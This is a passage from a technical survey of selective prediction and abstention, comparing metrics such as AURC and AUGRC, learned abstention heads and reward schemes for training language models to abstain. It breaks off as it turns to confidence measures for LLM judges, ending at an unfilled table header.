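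*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the AURC weights for a very large sample. If a share $G$ of all items have lower confidence than a given item, an error on that item has weight $-\ln(1-G)$. These weights average 1, so AURC is the error rate with errors reweighted by confidence, and developers can also train on it in this form. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, one at the 99th percentile has 4.6, and there is no upper limit. In AUGRC, the weight is $G$ itself, so an error at the highest confidence counts twice as much as one at the median.

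Traub and colleagues consider the AURC weights excessive, because a benchmark of confidence scores has to consider all the items, including those the judge would withhold. At 10% coverage, judge A's selective risk of 100% refers to one verdict out of ten, but AURC gives this point the same weight as the point at full coverage, where two wrong verdicts get through. They list five requirements for a measure that covers all thresholds:

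1. It depends on both the accuracy of the predictions and the ranking quality of the confidence score.
2. If one of these improves and the other stays the same, the measure improves.
3. It assesses ranking by how far the order is from the best one, as the failure AUROC does.
4. It works with any confidence score, including one from a separate model.
5. It works with other definitions of error besides right or wrong.

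In their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five requirements. The failure AUROC ignores accuracy, so it doesn't meet the first two. Scoring rules such as the Brier score, the mean squared error of stated probabilities, require confidence scores to be probabilities, and they measure ranking and calibration together. AURC doesn't meet the second and third requirements.

Adding a third judge to the example shows the second failure. Judge C makes 3 errors in 10, at ranks 4, 5 and 6. It is less accurate than judge A, and its failure AUROC is 0.43, so it also ranks its errors worse. Yet its AURC is 0.259, better than judge A's 0.303. Its AUGRC is 0.18, which is worse than 0.11, as the requirement demands. AUGRC always behaves this way, because in a large sample it depends on nothing except accuracy $a$ and the failure AUROC:

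$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

For judges A and B the formula gives 0.10, and the remaining 0.01 comes from having only 10 items.

To see whether the choice of measure affects real comparisons, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, once by AURC and once by AUGRC. The top three scores differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. They repeated the ranking on 500 resamples of each test set, and the order under each measure was mostly stable, so chance variation in the test data doesn't explain the differences.

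A few errors can change how AURC ranks two systems, as in one comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The first system had higher accuracy and better ranking quality than the second, but a worse AURC. Among all 13 systems compared, it ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC. It made 446 errors on the test set, and four of them, made at very high confidence, produced the peaks in its curve up to about 27% coverage. Those four images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC was partly measuring mistakes in the reference labels. This is a concern for LLM judges, because their reference labels are often human preferences on which annotators disagree.

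The five requirements don't settle the question. The third effectively requires every swap of neighbours to count the same, which excludes AURC by definition, but someone may have good reason to want unequal weights. For example, an overseer that accepts only a judge's most confident verdicts operates at the low-coverage end of the curve. At coverages up to 40%, judge B would make no errors while judge A would be wrong on at least a quarter of accepted verdicts, yet AUGRC scores them equally.

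Herzog and colleagues chose excess AURC for this reason. They evaluated classifiers that label Android apps as malware or harmless and send doubtful ones to analysts. A confident error never reaches an analyst, however strict the threshold, so they wanted a measure that penalizes such errors heavily. AUGRC, which they also considered, ranked their systems similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical rankings). They advise reading excess AURC together with a measure of detection performance, because excess AURC depends on the error rate.

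AUGRC seems the better default for general comparisons of confidence scores, mainly because a few bad labels can't dominate it. An average over all coverages is less useful to a developer who knows that the judge will run at low coverage, so Traub and colleagues suggest restricting AUGRC to the relevant range.

### An area does not choose a threshold

A deployed judge uses one threshold, and the judge with the better area under the curve may be worse at that point. Judge B has half of judge A's AURC. But from 60% to 90% coverage, judge A has half of judge B's selective risk, because judge A's accepted set contains only one error. A developer who must cover 80% of comparisons would get 12.5% errors with judge A and 25% with judge B. At 40% coverage, judge B has the lower risk. The curves cross at 50% coverage, and neither AURC nor AUGRC shows this.

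A language model trained to decline questions it can't answer has one coverage and one selective risk, so it has no risk-coverage curve. To compare such a model with a confidence-based method, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* adjusts the method's threshold until its coverage matches the trained model's, then compares their selective risks.

Papers on selective prediction often report individual points on the risk-coverage curve as well as the area under it. *ShiftGuard* reports selective risk at coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%. *When should we trust the annotation?* instead fixes a target risk, checks on held-out data that the actual risk meets it, and reports the coverage that each score achieves. Risk at fixed coverage is the useful figure when abstention is capped, and coverage at a target risk is useful when risk is capped.

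Even at one operating point, the result depends on which metric the developer uses. Herzog and colleagues measured the share of a month's errors that fell among the 400 most uncertain apps, and the F1 score, which combines missed malware with false alarms, on the apps the system accepted. The systems ranked differently on the two measures, with an absolute correlation below 0.4. A system can flag many of its errors and still lower its F1 score if it also withholds many correct detections. Abstaining lowered the F1 score on accepted apps for most of the classifiers.

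Risk estimates are also least certain at the low-coverage end of a curve. With 1,000 labelled comparisons, 10% coverage leaves 100 verdicts. If the true selective risk there is 5%, the standard error of the estimate is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 points for the same risk at full coverage. At 2% coverage, only 20 verdicts remain, and finding no errors among them is compatible with a true error rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence. Sharp spikes and dips at the left of published curves often reflect one or two items.

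This noise also affects AURC, which weights the left end of the curve most heavily. In a sample of 1,000, one wrong label on the most confident verdict adds about 0.0075 to AURC, which is as large as the area under the ideal curve for a judge with a 12% error rate. The same label adds 0.001 to AUGRC.

Zhou and colleagues show that the usual estimate of AURC is biased in finite samples. They also analyse a second estimator with slightly smaller weights. Both converge to the true value as the sample grows, but they can be far apart with 10 verdicts. Judge A's area is 0.303 by the usual formula and 0.249 by the second, because the two formulas give the top-ranked item different weights. Judge B's two estimates are 0.149 and 0.139. So a difference of a few hundredths between two judges on a small test set means little without an interval around each estimate.

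### Calibration and ranking quality

The confidence scores affect the curve only through their order. If a developer applies any strictly increasing function to the scores, the thresholds change, but each coverage level still has the same accepted verdicts, so the curve stays the same. For example, halving every score gap in a two-answer reward model lowers a stated confidence of 95% to 81% without changing the curve.

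Calibration measures something else. The usual statistic is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator groups verdicts into bins by stated confidence and finds the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of verdicts in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

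A judge can do perfectly on expected calibration error (ECE) and fail on the risk-coverage curve, or the reverse. Suppose a judge is right 88% of the time and assigns 88% confidence to every verdict. Its ECE is zero, but its risk-coverage curve is flat because no threshold can separate its errors from its correct verdicts. A judge that assigns 60% confidence to every correct verdict and 55% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet a threshold between those two values would remove every error.

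Chow's rule with a fixed cost needs calibration at the threshold, while a cap on risk or abstention needs only a good order.

Developers often recalibrate a model after training by fitting a function that maps stated confidence to observed accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue that this does little for selective prediction because most such functions don't change the order of the scores. Some can make selective prediction worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives all the scores in a range the same value, so the system has to choose among those items at random.

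Temperature scaling, the most common method, is a partial exception. It divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities. This preserves the order of the items when there are two possible answers, but may not when there are three or more. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three options, which could be "first answer", "second answer" and "tie". One item has raw scores of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At $T=1$ their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first item is more confident. At $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second is more confident. Such reversals require closely matched scores, so they are rare and their effect is usually small. In an earlier account of the same analysis, his thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), Rabanser wrote that order-preserving calibration cannot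 reduce the distance to the ideal curve at all, but he and Papernot later wrote that it can have a limited effect.

To improve the order substantially, a developer needs new information about each item. One way to get it is to compare several independently trained models, which may disagree on an item even when each is confident. Another is to train a separate component to predict errors from the model's internal representation of the input.

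### Where the gap to the ideal curve comes from

Rabanser and Papernot measure a selective classifier by its distance from the ideal curve at each coverage. If a judge has accuracy $a$ when it answers everything, an ideal ordering would accept all its correct verdicts first. Its accuracy at coverage $c$ would be

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c > a.\end{cases}$$

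The selective classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is this ideal accuracy minus the judge's actual accuracy at coverage $c$. At 80% coverage, the gap is 12.5 percentage points for judge A and 25 for judge B. Integrating the gap over all coverages gives the excess AURC, so the gap at each coverage shows where the excess arises.

They then derive an upper limit on the gap as a sum of five terms.

| Source | What it measures | What can reduce it |
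|---|---|---|
| Noise in the labels | How often even the best possible verdict would be wrong on the accepted items | Repeated or cleaner labels |
| Approximation error | Accuracy lost because the model doesn't give the best possible verdict | A more capable model |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost because the score accepts the wrong items | Ensembles, or a component that learns to predict errors |
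| Sampling error | Random variation in a finite test set | More labelled items |
| Other practical errors | Imperfect training, and differences between training and test data | Better optimization, or training for the new conditions |

The ranking term has the clearest definition. Let $\eta_h(x)$ be the true probability that the model's verdict on item $x$ is right. The best feasible policy accepts the share $c$ of items with the highest $\eta_h$. The ranking term is the average $\eta_h$ on those items minus the average $\eta_h$ on the share $c$ with the highest confidence scores. It is zero when the two sets are the same.

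The approximation term needs a correction. The paper describes it as the distance from the best possible verdict, but the printed formula compares $\eta_h$ with the probability of label 1. The formula matches the description only on items where label 1 is the better choice, and the upper bound can fail on other items.

Because of the first term, a gap can remain even when nothing is wrong with the judge. Suppose that on every pair 90% of people prefer one answer, and the judge always picks it. Against the label of one randomly chosen person, the judge is right 90% of the time at every coverage. The ideal curve is calculated as if all the errors could be ranked last, so this judge has an excess AURC of 0.095, which no change to the confidence score could reduce.

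The sum of the five terms is an upper limit on the gap and can exceed it, so the terms don't divide the gap into exact shares. Rabanser and Papernot also note that one change often affects several terms. For example, a larger model usually makes better predictions and also ranks them better.

They tested the terms separately, mostly on images. A simple convolutional network had a larger gap than two bigger networks on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars. Curves were also worse for images whose labels human annotators disputed. The gap widened on corrupted images and on tissue slides from a different hospital. Temperature scaling greatly reduced ECE but left the gap almost unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced both.

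A smaller set of experiments used Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. The confidence score was the probability of the first token of the answer.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess AURC of random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 |
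| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 |

The last column isn't from the paper. It follows from the accuracy $a$, since random order has an excess AURC of $-a\ln a$ in a large sample. Greater capacity reduces the gap in absolute terms, as Rabanser and Papernot conclude, but the excess for random order falls in nearly the same proportion. On ARC-Challenge, both models have an excess AURC that is 35% of the random-order value. On MMLU, the figure is 35% for the smaller model and 37% for the larger. The larger model makes fewer errors, but its confidence is no better at identifying them. Comparing judges of different accuracy by excess AURC alone would hide this.

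Rabanser and Papernot also sorted MMLU questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, and compared the easiest quarter with the noisiest. The smaller model's excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Ranking answers at random gives an average excess AURC of at most 0.368, whatever the accuracy, so on the noisiest quarter the model's confidence ranked its answers at best slightly better than chance. They attribute this to noise in the labels, but their sorting method can't fully separate ambiguous questions, where better labels would help, from difficult ones, where a better model would.

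They also offer a test for ranking error that doesn't require knowing the true probabilities. The developer trains a small network on held-out data to predict whether each of the main model's predictions is wrong, using that model's internal features. If this network predicts errors better than the main model's own confidence does, the confidence score is missing information that the model contains. On CIFAR-10, the small network improved very little during training. On CIFAR-100, it did much better than ordinary confidence, with or without temperature scaling, but only slightly better than the average of five networks.

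## Learned abstention heads

A threshold on a finished model can only use the confidence that the model already provides. Some researchers instead add an extra output, or "head", that decides whether to accept each prediction, and train it together with the rest of the network. The head might find errors that ordinary confidence misses, and the network might become more accurate on the items it accepts. Later evidence supports the second benefit more than the first.

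### SelectiveNet's three heads

SelectiveNet (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) is a network whose shared layers feed three heads. The prediction head gives the class. The selection head gives a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and the network answers only if this exceeds 0.5. The auxiliary head also predicts the class but is used only during training.

The developer chooses a target coverage $\kappa$ in advance. If $\ell_i$ is the prediction loss on image $i$ and $g_i$ is its selection score, the selective loss on $n$ images is

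$$L_{\text{sel}} = \frac{\sum_i g_i \ell_i}{\sum_i g_i} + \beta \max\Big(0,\ \kappa - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_i\Big)^2.$$

The first term is the average loss on accepted images, and the second penalizes coverage below the target. Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0, and the target is 75%. Accepting all four gives an average loss of 0.6. Rejecting the last one lowers the average to 0.13 and meets the target exactly. Rejecting the third as well would lower it to 0.1, but coverage would fall to 50%. With $\beta = 32$, the value used in the experiments, the penalty would be 2.

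The full objective gives equal weight to this loss and to the auxiliary head's ordinary loss on all the images:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{sel}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{aux}}.$$

Geifman and El-Yaniv justify training for one coverage level with the example of an exam that covers ten topics but asks students to answer only five questions. A student who studies the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten. But that student has to know which topics are easy before studying them, and a network at the start of training can't distinguish easy images from hard ones. With the selective loss alone, it would concentrate on the wrong part of the training set and overfit to it. The auxiliary head prevents this because it is trained to classify every image, so the shared layers keep learning from all of them.

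A network may meet its coverage target in training but miss it on new images. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for 75% coverage accepted 80.2% of the test images. Resetting the threshold on unlabelled images corrects this. With 1,000 such images, coverage is within 4.3 percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

The main comparison was with an ordinary network that abstains when the probability of its top class is low. Researchers call this probability the softmax response, after the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. The error counts below are based on the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

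| Coverage | SelectiveNet: selective risk | Softmax response: selective risk | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.43% | 2.89% | about 219 and 260 |
| 80% | 0.86% | 1.05% | about 69 and 84 |
| 70% | 0.32% | 0.42% | about 22 and 29 |

The relative improvement is largest at 70% coverage, but it amounts to about seven images. SelectiveNet also trains a new network for each coverage level, so both its predictions and its selection scores differ from the baseline's, and the table can't separate their effects.

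### Abstention as a bet

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, needed only one network for all coverage levels. They added an "abstain" class to the usual $m$ classes. No training image has this label. Instead, the loss treats each prediction as a bet on a horse race, in which the network divides its money between the classes and a reserve. A bet on the true class pays $o$ times the stake, bets on other classes lose everything, and the reserve keeps its value. If $b_y$ is the share on the true class and $b_0$ is the reserve, training maximizes the average of

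$$\log(o\,b_y + b_0).$$

The payoff $o$ must lie between 1 and $m$. Below 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the network should always abstain. Above $m$, betting equally on every class guarantees a profit, so the network should never abstain.

With two classes, the best strategy has a simple form. If the more probable class has probability $p$, the network should bet

$$b = \frac{po - 1}{o - 1} \quad \text{if } p > \frac{1}{o},$$

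and otherwise keep everything in reserve. The cut-off $1/o$ corresponds to the threshold $1-c$ in Chow's rule. With a payoff of 1.25, the network starts betting at a probability of 80%. It should bet half its money at 90% and three quarters at 95%.

The best reserve thus depends only on $p$, so ranking items by an ideal gambler's reserve would be no better than ranking them by the true top probability. An ideal gambler would also give every item below the cut-off the same reserve, so those items could not be ranked against each other. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal reserve can be calculated from the class probabilities without this training, but argue that the loss is useful because it leads the network to learn better internal features.

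"Deep Gamblers" illustrates this with two overlapping clusters of points and a third cluster that appears only in the test data. The trained model rejected the third cluster about as readily as the points between the first two. Ranking points by the entropy of the predicted probabilities instead rejected the third cluster only after most of the data. However, the third cluster's centre lies exactly on the line that best separates the first two, where even an ideal classifier would be unsure, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to unfamiliar items that fall well inside one class's region.

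### An extra class or a separate rejector

In the usual version of the extra-class method, the system abstains when the "abstain" class has the highest score. Cortes and colleagues instead use a separate function, called a rejector, to decide when to abstain. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) gives an example in which the rejector succeeds and the extra class fails.

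In a simple version of the example, each item is a point in a disc of radius 1, with coordinates $u$ and $v$. If $u$ is zero or negative, the label is 1 or 2 with equal probability. If $u$ is positive, the label is 1 when $v$ is positive and 2 otherwise. For a judge, $u$ could be its familiarity with the subject and $v$ the apparent advantage of the first answer. The best policy is to abstain on the left half of the disc and predict from the sign of $v$ on the right.

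A separate rejector can do this with two linear functions, $v$ to predict the label and $u$ to decide when to abstain. With an extra class, the two labels have scores $v$ and $-v$, and the abstain class has a linear score $s$. The system abstains where $s \ge |v|$. This region is a wedge, so it can't match the half disc. If $s = -u$, the wedge covers only half of the items whose labels are coin flips. Moving the wedge to the right covers more of them, but the system also abstains on items whose labels are certain.

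The extra class works if its score can be a more complicated function, such as $|v| - u$. Deep networks can represent such functions. The failure also depends on Mao's requirement that all the linear functions be equally steep. If $s$ could be $-100u$, the wedge would cover nearly the whole left half of the disc. So the example is mainly a reason to expect that an extra class will sometimes be harder to learn.

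In Mao's experiments on small images, the separate rejector consistently beat earlier extra-class methods when the classifier was trained first and then held fixed. It performed comparably to those methods when the two were trained together.

### Ordinary confidence catches up

In *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022), Feng and colleagues trained networks with methods such as SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers, then ignored the learned selectors and ranked predictions by softmax response. Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, report that this combination performed better than both the learned selectors and softmax response on a conventionally trained network. This suggests that the special training improved the classifier but produced a selector weaker than softmax response.

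Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones. They divided each method's selective risk by that of a classifier that always predicts the most common class, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement. On the two-class datasets at 70% coverage, softmax response averaged 0.363, the average softmax response of several networks 0.365, and Deep Gamblers 0.564. The multi-network average ranked first overall, but between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best at each coverage level. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that softmax response beats every learned selector, but it does show that the extra work of using a learned selector needs justification.

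Learned selectors can also change the mix of classes among the accepted items. On seven datasets where one class was rare, SelectiveNet at 70% coverage reduced that class's share of the accepted items to 0.375 times its original share. Most methods had this problem to some degree, but it was worst with SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers. A safety judge with such a selector could withhold most of its "unsafe" verdicts.

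Mishra and colleagues offer an explanation for SelectiveNet's weakness. Its selection head learns from the losses on training images, but a deep network may eventually classify nearly all of those images correctly, leaving little information in the losses about which new images will be difficult. Their method adds a term to the objective that pulls the selection score towards the softmax response, the signal the selection head was meant to replace. They report better results than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers on three image datasets.

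The explanation doesn't apply to a selector that learns from a fixed model's errors on fresh data. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested such a selector with the language model Qwen3-14B. The model generated 8,000 answers to trivia questions, and a separately trained copy learned to predict which were correct. The baseline was the original model's calibrated reply when asked whether each answer was true. On 2,000 new TriviaQA questions, averaged over two thresholds, the learned selector had 30.9% coverage and 14.5% selective risk, compared with 20.2% and 23.0% for the baseline.

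A logistic regression trained on the same 8,000 labels, but with only the original confidence score as input, gave no improvement, so the selector must have learned something from the questions and answers that the score did not contain. The selector was less successful on questions from another dataset, NQ-Open. It did better than the baseline there, but under a scoring rule that penalized errors, it did worse than abstaining on every question.

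### Training language models to say "I don't know"

A language model can learn to abstain without a special head, since it can write "I don't know" as its answer. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives one reward for a correct answer, another for an error and a third for an abstention. TruthRL, a method from 2026, uses +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and an adjustable reward $r$ for abstaining. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so the model should answer when

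$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

This is Chow's rule again, and raising the abstention reward $r$ should gradually lower coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* tested this by training a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of five values of $r$ from −1 to 0. At −1, where abstaining earns the same reward as an error, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, although the ideal policy would abstain only on answers with less than a 5% chance of being right. Raising $r$ further hardly changed coverage.

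The main experiments in the same study included a positive reward for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Answer if $p$ exceeds | Coverage, Natural Questions | Coverage, PopQA | Coverage, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 51.7% | 19.5% | 73.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50.6% | 19.7% | 72.7% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47.0% | 23.2% | 72.7% |

On PopQA, the model answered more often when the reward for abstaining was higher. With that reward at +0.5, every accepted answer should have had at least a 75% chance of being correct, but 38% of accepted answers on Natural Questions and 29% on PopQA were wrong.

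The jump may partly come from GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in these experiments. GRPO samples several responses to each question. In its standard form, it subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four responses are wrong, earning −1 each, and one abstains. Dividing by the standard deviation gives abstaining the same training signal whether it earns −0.9 or 0. If abstaining earns −1, all five rewards are equal, so there is no signal favoring it.

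Another difficulty, which Terven and colleagues point out, is that when all the sampled responses are answers, changing the penalty for answering changes every reward by the same amount, and subtracting the average cancels the change. They omitted the division by the standard deviation, but their results were still inconclusive. When the confidence threshold in the prompt rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage on TriviaQA fell by 2.0 percentage points in a model whose reward depended on that threshold and by 2.2 points in a model whose reward did not.

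Abstention training can still lower the error rate. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* compared TruthRL with a confidence threshold on the original model at the same coverage. Of the questions on which TruthRL abstained, the original model would have answered 84.3% incorrectly. The threshold did equally well, at 84.6%, when confidence was measured by how closely repeated answers agreed in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, as it did for the image classifiers of Feng and colleagues.

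The study trained the same models only for accuracy, then used a threshold on the score of a small classifier, which reads the model's internal activations, to decide when to abstain. Averaged over three models, three datasets and three abstention rewards, this method's selective risk was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and it was lower in 17 of the 27 comparisons. The advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where the gap was 5.1 points. The threshold method did slightly worse than TruthRL on the other two models, but its coverage can be adjusted after training.

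### Rewarding a useful ranking

Another approach is to make the model answer every question and state a confidence, then use reinforcement learning to improve how those confidences rank the answers. The developer can choose the abstention threshold later. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* introduces RLSR, which turns AURC into a reward. Each answer's reward is its AURC weight, positive if the answer is correct and negative if it is wrong. RLSR adds the reward for correct answers, since AURC itself only penalizes errors.

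Ranking the whole dataset at every training step would be impractical, so RLSR computes these rank-based weights over batches of 1,536 answers, 32 for each of 48 questions. In each batch, the most confident answer gains or loses about 7.9, and one ranked in the middle gains or loses about 0.7.

After RLSR training on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, Qwen2.5-7B had an AURC of 0.44 on similar questions. Its AURC was 0.51 after training with RLCR, which rewards accuracy and calibration, and 0.56 after training for accuracy alone. At 10% coverage, 66.0% of RLSR's answers were correct, compared with 53.5% of RLCR's. RLSR's calibration error was worse, at 0.24 compared with 0.05 for RLCR, which fits the earlier distinction between calibration and ranking quality.

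On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the developers chose thresholds for a target accuracy of 75%. On the test set, RLSR reached 78.9% accuracy at 3.0% coverage (about 30 of 38 answers correct), and RLCR reached 72.2% at 1.4% coverage (about 13 of 18). One more correct answer would have put RLCR above the target, so the test is weak evidence about which method controls errors better.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026), in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, reward coverage at chosen levels of risk. Their method, CARE, pools answers to many questions and sorts them by confidence. For each risk level, it finds the threshold $\tau$ that accepts the most answers without exceeding that level. An answer with stated confidence $s$ then receives

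$$\pm\,|s-\tau|^q,$$

where the sign is positive for a correct answer above the threshold or a wrong answer below it, and negative otherwise. The exponent $q$ controls how much distance from the threshold matters. With $q=2$, a wrong answer at confidence 0.8 earns 0.01 if a strict risk level puts the threshold at 0.9. It loses 0.04 if a looser one puts the threshold at 0.6. Training on several risk levels at once therefore encourages finer distinctions than pushing every correct answer to 1 and every wrong answer to 0.

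CARE also rewards the model for using a wide range of confidence values, because models tend to repeat round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9. After training on maths problems, CARE averaged 42.4% coverage at 5% risk on three maths benchmarks, compared with 0.8% for RLCR. These figures use the threshold that works best on the test labels, so a deployed system would probably cover less.

A separate classifier, paired with a model trained only for accuracy, came close to CARE on the maths benchmarks, with an AURC of 0.128 against 0.125. Its coverage at 5% risk was 33.6%. On general knowledge and reasoning questions, however, its coverage was 1.5%, against 15.9% for CARE. In this case, learning to state confidence seems to have transferred better to new subjects than the separate classifier did.

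The two papers report conflicting comparisons of RLSR and RLCR. RLSR's developers report that, after maths training, it had an AURC of 0.24 on maths, better than RLCR's 0.26. When Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained both methods themselves, RLSR had an AURC of 0.217 and RLCR 0.193. The training and test setups may differ, so it remains unclear which method is better.

### Does the model follow a stated threshold?

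*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested whether users can control how certain a model must be before it answers by stating a threshold in the prompt. The test used 12 versions of open language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told each model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below the threshold, and gave the score for abstaining.

At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. An evaluator who saw only the 91% rate could easily conclude that the models were obeying a strict threshold.

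A model might fail this test because it misjudges its own chances of being right, so Moon told the model the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average score was 0.037. Larger models may do better, since four frontier models in an earlier test that Moon cites abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, though, they still scored worse than if they had abstained every time.

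Moon then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on examples of correct decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold absent from training, although a looser threshold should produce more answers. Training on four thresholds largely corrected this, with coverage of 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. Both versions were still highly sensitive to the prompt's wording. When the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, coverage at 0.75 rose to about 93%.

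A threshold outside the model avoids this problem but doesn't guarantee good decisions. Moon calibrated an external threshold on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA. At 0.75, it did worse than abstaining on every question.

### From answering to judging

The language models in these studies all answer questions. None of the studies trained an LLM judge to abstain on its own verdicts, so they don't show how well the methods would work for judges. The closest is the selector of Terven and colleagues, which, like a judge, reads a question and an answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. Its training rewarded correct assessments but gave it no option to abstain.

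The rewards in RLSR and CARE require only a confidence and a label for whether the output was correct, so a developer could apply them to a judge that compares two answers, using human preferences as the labels. Those labels would be less reliable than the answers to maths problems, and RLSR would share AURC's sensitivity to wrong labels on the most confident verdicts.

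## How an LLM judge's confidence is measured

A judge that was not trained to abstain can still be selective if the developer has a confidence score to compare with a threshold. The developer can calculate a score from the judge's output probabilities, ask the judge to state one, present the same comparison in several forms and check whether its verdicts agree, or train a small model on its internal activations. These methods differ in how much computing and what kind of access they need.

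| Signal | Calls to the judge per pair | Access | Labelled pairs behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict token | 1 | Token probabilities | None |
| Stated confidence | 1 | Text only | None |
| Agreement after swapping the answers | 2 | Text only | None |
| Bidirectional Preference Entropy | 2 | Token probabilities | None |
| Simulated Annotators | Usually 5 | Token probabilities | Up to 25 |
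| Linear probe | 1 | Internal activations | Thousands |

The last column leaves out the labelled pairs that a developer needs for setting the threshold, whichever signal they use.

### Token probability and stated confidence

Before a judge writes "A" or "B", it gives each of these tokens a raw score, called a logit. If the logits are $l_A$ and $l_B$, the probability of "A" is

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{l_A}}{e^{l_A}+e^{l_B}} = \sigma(l_A - l_B),$$

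and the confidence is the larger of $p(A)$ and $1-p(A)$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with logits in place of reward scores. The score costs nothing beyond the verdict itself, but commercial services often withhold token probabilities.

Jung and colleagues tested this signal on AlpacaEval, a collection of human preferences between chat answers, using judges from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority on 72.4% of pairs, and its calibration error (ECE) was 0.217, so its average confidence was roughly 94%. Its failure AUROC, the probability that a wrong verdict has lower confidence than a right one, was 0.642. For the much smaller Mistral-7B, it was 0.457, slightly worse than random ordering.

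Token probability is also a poor measure of confidence for judges that write out their reasoning before they decide. That reasoning has usually determined the answer before the judge produces the verdict token. The token's probability then reflects how clearly the reasoning supports that answer, even though the judge might reach the other answer if it reasoned again.

Stated confidence is a number that the developer asks the judge to give along with its verdict. It adds only a few tokens and works with any model because it doesn't require token probabilities. In the same test, GPT-4-turbo's stated confidence was about as badly calibrated as its token probability, with an ECE of 0.215, and was worse at ranking errors, with a failure AUROC of 0.550. Badshah and colleagues found that stated confidence didn't usefully rank errors in four open models from 2024, with failure AUROCs between 0.450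 and 0.502 across three benchmarks.

### Simulated Annotators

People who run human evaluations usually collect several labels for each item and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. Simulated Annotators, the method of Jung and colleagues, imitates this with one model. The developer writes $N$ prompts, each containing $K$ example comparisons labelled by a different human annotator, and averages the judge's probabilities over the prompts:

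$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p(y \mid x, \text{examples from annotator } j).$$

Suppose $N=5$ and the prompts give probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 for the first answer. The average is 0.7, so the judge chooses the first answer with a confidence of 0.7. With only one of these prompts, the judge could have chosen the first answer with a confidence of 0.9, or chosen the other answer.

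Jung and colleagues compared their method with token probability, stated confidence and two altered versions of the method. One version replaced individual annotators' labels with the majority's labels, and the other used labels chosen by coin flip. The table gives the results for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval and on TL;DR, a set of human preferences between summaries.

| Signal | ECE, AlpacaEval | Failure AUROC, AlpacaEval | ECE, TL;DR | Failure AUROC, TL;DR |
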